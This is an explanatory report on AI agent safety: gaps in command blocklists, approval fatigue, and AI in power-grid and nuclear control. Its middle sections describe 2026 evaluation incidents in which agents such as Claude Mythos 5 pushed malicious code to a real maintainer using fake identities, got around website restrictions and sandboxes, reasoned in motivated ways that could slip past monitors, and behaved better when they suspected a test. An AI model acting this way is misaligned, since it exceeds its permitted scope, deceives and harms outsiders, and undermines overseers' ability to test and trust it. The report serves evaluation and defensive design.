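Prisma had foreseen that agents might erase databases. Its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that the tool would detect common coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and require explicit permission before running "migrate reset", which deletes and rebuilds a database. The safeguard did not cover "migrate diff", the comparison command through which the data was lost in July 2026.

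Lists of forbidden actions tend to have such gaps. A rule that looks for the usual delete command misses a program that removes the same files in another way. Listing what is permitted and blocking everything else is safer, because a forgotten item then causes an inconvenience instead of a loss. AgentSpec's rule for the robot takes this approach by listing the things the robot may pour water on. However, a complete list is hard to write for an agent with an open-ended job, and users who meet too many refusals will widen it.

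Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each allowed. An agent permitted to copy customer records into a temporary file for analysis, and also to upload files to a website, could publish the records. The PocketOS deletion began similarly, when the agent read a file and used a token it found there, both of which coding agents do legitimately every day.

AgentSpec's rules can cover some sequences of actions, because their conditions can take the agent's earlier actions into account. But someone still has to anticipate the sequence, and 20 permitted actions can form 3.2 million sequences of five. Cumulative limits help more than rules about single steps. A rule that allows an agent to delete up to 100 records at a time would still let it delete all 1,206 executives' records in 13 commands. A daily limit of 100 would stop it after the first command, even if nobody had foreseen why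 it would delete them.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person for permission works even in situations that the rule writers didn't foresee, but people who approve many harmless requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request arrives about once in 50 days, after thousands of harmless ones that look much like it. If the agent needs permission only for irreversible actions on live systems, perhaps twice a day, the person sees 100 requests in those 50 days and has time to study each one.

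Even AgentSpec's hand-written rules produced many unnecessary questions. In a test made up entirely of risky tasks, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs (17%) harmless. That share would probably be far higher in ordinary work, where risky actions are rare.

An attentive person can also approve the wrong thing. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A developer who saw that command during a staging task might well have assumed the same. The July command looked like a harmless comparison, and many users of vibe-coding tools cannot read database commands. A useful approval request would describe the consequence, for example that the volume holds the live bookings database and that a customer wrote to it four seconds ago.

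Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The text message is the better idea, because an agent that can look up a volume can also type its name.

Letting people undo an agent's actions demands less of their attention than asking them to approve each one. With delayed deletion, someone only has to notice afterwards that data is missing, instead of spotting the dangerous request among thousands. Rental firms with customers at the counter notice missing data quickly. Approval is therefore best kept for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or paying a stranger.

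### Safeguards that cause outages

Operators can reasonably object to more automatic checks because a check can stop a healthy system. If a company's agents carry out 50,000 actions a day and a safeguard wrongly blocks one in 10,000, there will be five false stops a day. If each interrupts a service for ten minutes, the company loses about 300 hours of service a year. By comparison, PocketOS's disruption had lasted about 30 hours when Crane described it. Short interruptions do less harm than lost data, but a company that counts only downtime could rationally switch such a safeguard off.

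Stopping an agent is not always safe either. Halting it halfway through restructuring a database may leave the app with neither the old structure nor the new one. Database transactions prevent much of this problem by applying a group of changes completely or not at all, but an agent's work often extends over several systems that no single transaction covers.

A drawback of delayed deletion is that the data still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user describes deleting a service and being unable to install a new one because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. If a live system is failing because its disk is full, a 48-hour wait could prolong the outage. The operator needs a way to override the delay, and the agent must not have access to it.

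A safeguard may contribute to the kind of loss it is meant to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to a lesser model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed. The link is unproven, but switching models mid-task changes the system the user was relying on.

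These problems are a reason to choose safeguards carefully, since they affect some much less than others. If an agent only manages domains, giving it a token that cannot delete storage won't block any legitimate work, and keeping a backup at another site doesn't interrupt anything. Checks that evaluate each action as it happens are more likely to cause outages. Operators can first run these checks in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, then turn on the ones that rarely interfere with legitimate work.

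## Whether tests predict what an agent will do

Operators restrict what an agent can access partly because they don't know what it will try. Better tests would reduce that uncertainty, and researchers have made progress in predicting whether a language model will succeed at a given task. It is much harder to predict whether an agent will stay within its limits when the permitted methods fail. In 2026, several agents broke such limits on the live internet. The newest models also often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes good test results harder to interpret.

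### Predicting success from a task's demands

An average score reveals little about any single task. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that figure can't tell a user whether it will solve one particular problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore measure the tasks as well as the models:

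1. A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, following written rubrics. A rating of 0 means that the question makes no demand of that kind, and the highest rating is "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two record how unusual the question is and how much work it contains.
2. The model under study answers the questions. Its success at each level of demand gives it an ability level on each scale, and these levels form its profile.
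3. A small program called an assessor learns from the ratings and results to estimate the chance of success on a new question. It also uses a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

A task can be rated by how much of each ability it demands. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved without her seeing might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. If a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four such scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing abilities with demands on each scale also explains the failure, which an average score can't do.

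The researchers applied the method to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The assessors predicted individual results better than two less transparent methods, one based on numerical summaries of the question text and the other on fine-tuned language models. Their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in their training data. This result is more useful to a company because its own work rarely resembles a public benchmark. The company could use the assessors to send each task to a model that is likely to succeed, or to reject tasks on which failure is likely and damaging.

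*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. The scales are harder to apply to agents because an agent's task changes as it works, whereas a question's demands are fixed when someone writes it. The PocketOS agent began with a routine job in a test environment, then found a token in an unrelated file. Nobody rating the job beforehand would have included the decision about whether to use that token.

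That decision was also not a matter of ability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could extend their scales to tendencies that affect safety. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls measuring tendencies a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what models can do, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

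### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

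In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

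The test was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This resembles distribution shift, except that the agent changed rather than its surroundings. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, but they cannot be treated as independent trials because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

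### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that the model treated them as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident without internet access.

They used compaction, a common technique for long tasks in which software replaces the older part of an agent's record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.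 When the model continued, another model invented its tools' responses.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred one. Operators normally put such prohibitions in the main instructions, where they may have more effect than in a summary.

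Anthropic found something similar in four other incidents, in which a faulty set-up had connected supposedly closed tests to the internet. Anthropic edited the record of one to make clear that it was not a simulation, and Mythos 5 still acted.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answers and conduct as Mythos 5. They often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but was slight or absent in the rest.

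A developer could easily mistake a model's good answers for evidence that it will behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Or the question itself may draw the model's attention to the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

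### Reasoning that favours the task

When Mythos 5 did address whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 produced such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

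Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they did not have the details of the training. They also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn and found that, as the task went on, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this.

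This weakens a common safeguard, in which a second model reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents because the agent's reasoning made the action look legitimate. A monitor can avoid this problem by checking the action against a fixed list of permitted targets, whatever justification the agent gives.

### One hundred other scenarios

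To find out whether the incident was isolated, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each has a permitted target and begins with a summary of failed attempts. AISI counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. In the table, the GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
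|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

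Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it reasoned that the attack was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies would meet fewer obstacles, and the rates for OpenAI's next two models were higher. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of space for its record in 153 of its 200 runs.

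Some models behaved very differently in this test and in the replay. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attempted delivery in the 100 scenarios, yet all three often continued the attack in the replay. Part of the difference is that preparation counted as continuing in the replay. The models also started from a record in which Mythos 5 had already chosen its victim and prepared the code. A model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one already under way. An operator whose agents take over unfinished work from one another would need to test that situation separately.

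These percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because every scenario was a hacking exercise with the safety filters off. Opus 5 also both simulated the environment and classified the results. Comparing the models is more informative than any single rate.

### Workarounds on real websites

Evidence from outside such exercises is milder but points in the same direction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of conduct:

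- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than its earlier security incidents.

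In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The delay also matters for prediction, because a developer that finds such actions only months later cannot yet know how often its models take them.

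Persistence is also much of what makes agents useful. A programmer wants an agent that tries another method when the first one fails. But a broken link and a paywall can both block an agent from the result, and it has to infer which of them it is allowed to get around. Benchmarks that score only whether the agent finished the task give it credit even if it got around an obstacle it should have respected.

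Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already introduced a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, this program blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### When a model suspects a test

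A test is useful only if the agent would behave the same way outside it. Developers look for suspicion in the chain of thought, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer or action. Two kinds of suspicion have opposite effects:

- **The surroundings are simulated.** The model may then take actions it would avoid in reality, so the test may overstate the danger.
- **The test is about its conduct.** The model may then behave better than usual, so the test may understate the danger.

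GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs across AISI's 100 scenarios. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke its instructions. But a model can mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of such a belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators take bad conduct seriously even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

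Anthropic's models have become much more likely to suspect that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, considered it in 96% of cases.

Measured misconduct has fallen. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

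A simple formula shows how much suspicion can weaken such a result. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *m* its rate of misconduct in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The test measures

measured rate = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

An operator mostly wants to know *u*, because a model at work should rarely suspect a test. The levels of suspicion above come from AISI's tests and the rates of misconduct from Anthropic's, so combining them is only illustrative. For Mythos 5, with *s* at 2% and a measured rate of 39%, *u* must be between 38% and 40%. For Mythos 5.2, with *s* at 96% and a measured rate of 3.1%, *u* could be anything from zero to 78%, so the better score constrains *u* far less.

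### Two readings of the fall

One explanation is that Anthropic's training has improved. Newer models mostly say they did not attack because it would cause harm or go beyond the scope of their task, as one would expect if training had taught them to respect limits. A less hopeful explanation is that they have become better at recognising tests and behave well when they do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which mentioned they might be in a test generally did not attack. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought that test recognition might explain part of Opus 5.5's good record.

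XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. AISI's position is more cautious, since it concludes in its study only that it cannot confidently credit better training. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

By the same formula, if Mythos 5.2 were no better than Mythos 5 when unsuspecting, *u* would still be 39%, and suspicion would have to cut misconduct to 1.6%, a reduction of about 96%. If suspicion only halved misconduct, *u* would be about 6%, a large improvement over Mythos 5. Recognising tests can therefore explain the whole fall only if it almost eliminates misconduct. Some real improvement seems likely, but these figures cannot show how much.

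Testers could learn more by reporting misconduct separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. But if 96% of runs show such signs, a test of 1,000 runs leaves only 40 without them. Even if none of those 40 contained misconduct, the true rate in such runs could be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three. The 40 might also come from unusual scenarios, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

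More realistic tests would help, but the July incident has made realism harder to justify. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. AISI was right to make these changes, because they protect outsiders whatever an agent tries. But an agent without access to the real internet needs a simulated one, and capable models examine simulations closely. During one of AISI's simulated challenges, Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was mathematically valid, because a simulator that only writes plausible text could not have produced a valid one.

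## AI in power grids, nuclear plants and other infrastructure

An agent that deletes a database harms one company and its customers, but a mistake on a power grid can spread, because current shifts to other lines as soon as one goes out of service. Suppose three identical lines carry 240 MW to a city. Each carries 80 MW and can carry up to 130 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 120 MW each and the city still gets all its power. If two fail, the last line would have to carry 240 MW, so protective equipment disconnects it too. The city then draws power through other lines, which may overload as well, in what engineers call a cascading failure.

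Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI built for statistical uncertainty struggles with cascading failures, which fall outside the assumptions made in its training. They therefore recommend limiting what AI in critical infrastructure may do by itself. Most current uses that companies and agencies have made public fit that advice.

### Forecasts, advice and control

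Power companies and the US Energy Department are using AI for tasks that do not involve operating switches. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. National Grid is working with GridCARE to connect large new customers in New York sooner. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) describes how the department uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

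*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists mostly possible uses of AI in nuclear plants. AI could predict when parts need maintenance, find anomalies in inspection images, guide robots through areas too dangerous for people or take over simple operating tasks. Many proposals concern design and maintenance, where people may find the results easier to verify. A plant may also come to depend on AI without its operator having decided to use it, because commercial software will increasingly contain code written by language models.

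Language-model agents for grids are mostly research systems. One of them, GAIA, recommends actions but leaves every decision to human dispatchers. An AI that only gives advice can still cause damage. If its forecast of tomorrow's demand is 500 MW too low and operators schedule power stations accordingly, the grid will be 500 MW short.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry". They present this as a possibility, and the failures measured in grid agents come from simulations.

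### From a request to a simulated outage

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe an assistant for the control room of the Greek transmission grid. It works on a digital twin, a computer model of the network that uses real measurements, and cannot switch anything on the live grid. Suppose an operator asks what would happen if two particular lines failed at six in the evening:

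1. **Translation.** The language model picks one of nine permitted tools and writes a structured command containing the tool's name, the hour and the lines.
2. **Checks.** A program outside the model confirms that the tool is on the list and that the command has the right form.
3. **Approval.** Simulating an outage is one of three actions that need permission. The program asks the operator and issues a single-use token that is valid only for this exact command and, by default, for five minutes.
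4. **Simulation.** The twin calculates the flows and counts violations, such as a voltage more than 5% from its nominal value.
5. **Answer.** The model writes the text but may refer to results only by labels such as F1. The program inserts the numbers and adds a line stating which tool ran and with what inputs.

The model does no calculations because language models are bad at this kind of work without tools. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) tested ten language models on 200 questions about power systems. They answered only 39% correctly and did particularly badly on operating limits, network layout and numerical analysis.

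Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each with Mistral-Nemo, a small open model. The model chose the right tool and main inputs 96.5% of the time and completed 93.7% of all runs. In a separate comparison with three runs per task, they removed either the safeguards or the language model.

| | Full system | Model without safeguards | Fixed rules instead of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool and inputs | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
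| Ordinary tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Unapproved actions, in 45 runs that needed approval | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The model can interpret more requests than fixed rules can, but only the outside program keeps it within its permissions. When the model ran without that program, most of the failed tasks contained numbers the data did not support. This matches the experience of companies whose coding agents ignored written instructions.

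### The missing line

The safeguards do not check whether the command matches the request. In 3 of 60 runs that tested approval, the operator had asked about two lines and the model's command named only one. The model made the mistake when translating the request into a command, and the command passed the automatic checks because it used a permitted tool and had the correct form.

The twin's answer is then correct, but for a different question from the one the operator asked. In the example of the three lines to a city, losing one line causes no overload. An operator who asked about losing two would see no violations reported, might switch both off for maintenance, and could cut off the city.

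The 5% error rate is a rough estimate. The 60 runs repeat only 12 tasks, so all three errors could come from a single request. The test program also approved the proposals automatically in place of an operator, so the study does not show how often a person would notice the missing power line. An attentive operator could spot the omission in the list of inputs. Having operators select the power lines on a map would be more dependable, because the model would not have to translate the part of the request where an omission is most dangerous.

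### Commands for a live grid

An agent that sends commands to real equipment needs a check on their physical effects. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes such a check, in which the agent has no password for the equipment. A monitor turns the agent's proposal into one of a fixed set of commands, and a digital twin predicts the state of the grid after that command. The monitor releases the command only if the predicted state is within all limits.

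This would stop a command that overloads a line, but it can miss a command that is wrong in other ways. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a plan for restoring power that reads well but switches off the wrong feeder (a line that supplies a local area). The rest of the grid may stay within all its limits while the wrong neighbourhood has no electricity.

Some research agents instead learn from the result of each action. One in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) changes a simulated network, recalculates the flows and tries again until no violations remain. This method is reasonable in a simulator, where a bad attempt does no harm, but on a live grid the first bad attempt could cause an outage.

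A check that is too strict has its own dangers. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of agents in chemical plants, points out that rejecting every command would stop the agent from causing harm but also from helping the plant recover. In its design, the plant's ordinary controllers and protective interlocks stay active whatever the check decides, so the plant has a layer of protection that does not depend on the agent.

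A twin also depends on accurate data. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, notes that TwinGridShield accepted 30% of unsafe actions when its records overstated the capacity of lines by 20%. Xia studied a related problem on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations, where requests to feed in more solar power could push the voltage too high. When an attacker falsified the data that both the agent and a conventional safety check relied on, the check approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A check that also used independent electricity meters approved 3.1%.

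The better check also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so both kinds of error would probably be rarer in ordinary operation. Honest mistakes, such as recording a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, can mislead a check in the same way as an attack.

### Where an agent's guarantees end

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) looked for anything like an operational design domain for AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They found that none of the four fields systematically describes operating conditions in a way that "would say with confidence where an agent's guarantees end".

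The survey attributes this partly to how researchers test. Most evaluations use standard test networks, selected tasks or historical records, which can show that an agent works but not where it stops working. In rare events, recommendations from GAIA, the advisory model for dispatchers, could be correct but late or not urgent enough. The survey covers only published work, so some utilities may have stricter limits that they keep private.

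Ordinary code enforces the Greek assistant's permission rules, so they hold whatever the model writes. They held in all 1,416 runs with four models. But the evidence that the assistant translates requests correctly covers only the 118 test tasks, which come from templates and contain 87 distinct wordings, so nobody knows how it would handle a request that an operator writes in a hurry during a storm.

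An operational design domain should be easier to write for a grid agent than for one that browses the web, because the grid agent's tools and network are fixed. The Greek assistant already enforces one boundary by reporting the gap instead of answering when fewer than half of the expected measurements for a period are available. Its developers could address the missing-line error similarly, by sending any request that names several lines to a menu until the model handles such requests reliably.

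### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several parts that engineers had treated as independent. This can happen within a single control room if a second copy of a model reviews the first copy's commands, because an ambiguous request is likely to mislead both. A different model should catch more errors, but fewer than one would predict by multiplying the two error rates, because even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

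In Xia's tests, independent evidence helped more than another opinion based on the same evidence would have. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, often checked the independent meters without being required to, but they still approved some unsafe requests when the records assigned equipment to the wrong phase.

The same problem exists between companies. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each use an AI forecasting tool that fails badly on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two or more utilities will have a failure on the same day about once in 60 years, and the others can sell them power. If all ten buy the tool from one provider, and one failure in ten originates with that provider, all ten tools will fail together about once in 27 years, and no neighbour will be able to help. Each utility's tool still fails on one day in a thousand, so no utility could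 detect the difference from its own records.

Pendleton and colleagues worry about this concentration. They warned in 2024 about reliance on a few cloud companies and regard several large outages since then as confirmation. They add that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the tools operators want to use to end it. San Francisco's power cut similarly left many robotaxis waiting for remote help at once. Utility Dive reports that an audit of utilities in New York has also warned of a "growing dependency" on AI.

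The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that no single company can defend against weaknesses that cross corporate boundaries. It wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency CISA would lead the sector's protection, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The proposal might make attacks on a shared provider less likely to succeed, but ten utilities that depend on one provider would still fail together if that provider made a mistake.

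### What official bodies ask for

Official work on AI in infrastructure ranges from security advice to binding law. In December 2025, CISA and partners from six allied nations published joint guidance on integrating AI securely into operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* describes the guidance as following a 2024 Department of Homeland Security framework that covers all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. The framework distinguishes between attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or implementation.

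Security measures alone are unlikely to catch failures in the last group, which includes the missing line in the Greek tests. HSToday observes that an agent taking harmful actions can look just like one doing its job until the result appears. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that companies should be able to see what is happening on their industrial networks before they add AI. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial cybersecurity, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. It is still sound, because investigators who cannot reconstruct which commands reached a machine will struggle to tell an agent's mistake from an intruder's attack.

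The report for ONR advises the regulator, mainly on safety, and does not set rules. It recommends analysing the whole system, including the people who operate it, before the AI component. Operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise the symptoms of a malfunctioning AI, which is a different skill from running a reactor. Like the aviation drafts, the report concentrates on models that do not change in service. For a model that keeps learning, someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which the report describes as infeasible in most cases.

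The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties, which concern high-risk systems, do not apply yet. These systems include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Providers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

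An agent's intended use determines whether the Act's strictest duties apply to it. A system that disconnects overloaded lines would probably count as a safety component. An assistant that only answers questions might not, even if an operator switches off two lines because of its answer. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act fits agents poorly because it is based on the assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. A fixed set of tools, as in the Greek design, would make an agent easier to assess under such a law.

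### *Load-Bearing* and the cost of delay

Pendleton and colleagues propose that governments and companies apply to AI the practices that have made earlier technologies safe enough for critical systems, rather than keep AI out of infrastructure. They mainly argue for acting early. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. With AI, they expect changes to become very expensive once operators have built their work around it, whereas the current surge in investment could pay for resilience now.

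They also expect AI to replace some human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. If so, a utility should plan how it would operate without its AI provider while it still employs people who know how.

Waiting to introduce AI also carries safety risks. Until a robot can clean up a contaminated building, workers may have to go in. Wind and solar power make electricity supply less steady and grid operators' work harder, and Mylonas and colleagues argue that searching through many screens under time pressure slows operators down. These are good reasons to introduce tools that take over dangerous work or give people better information, but weaker reasons to let an agent operate switches. The agent may save only a few minutes compared with a tool that gives advice, and a wrong command can take effect before anyone reads it.

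Both concerns can be valid, as the example of the ten utilities shows. Suppose their old forecasting method failed on one day in 500, twice as often as the AI tool. Over 27 years, the AI tool would prevent about 100 forecast failures across the ten utilities, but it would also cause all ten forecasts to fail together on about one day. Rather than refuse the tool, the utilities could run both methods and have a person investigate whenever the two forecasts differ widely. That would preserve most of the benefit and could reveal a fault at the shared provider before the power ran short, as long as the old method did not rely on the same provider or the same faulty data.
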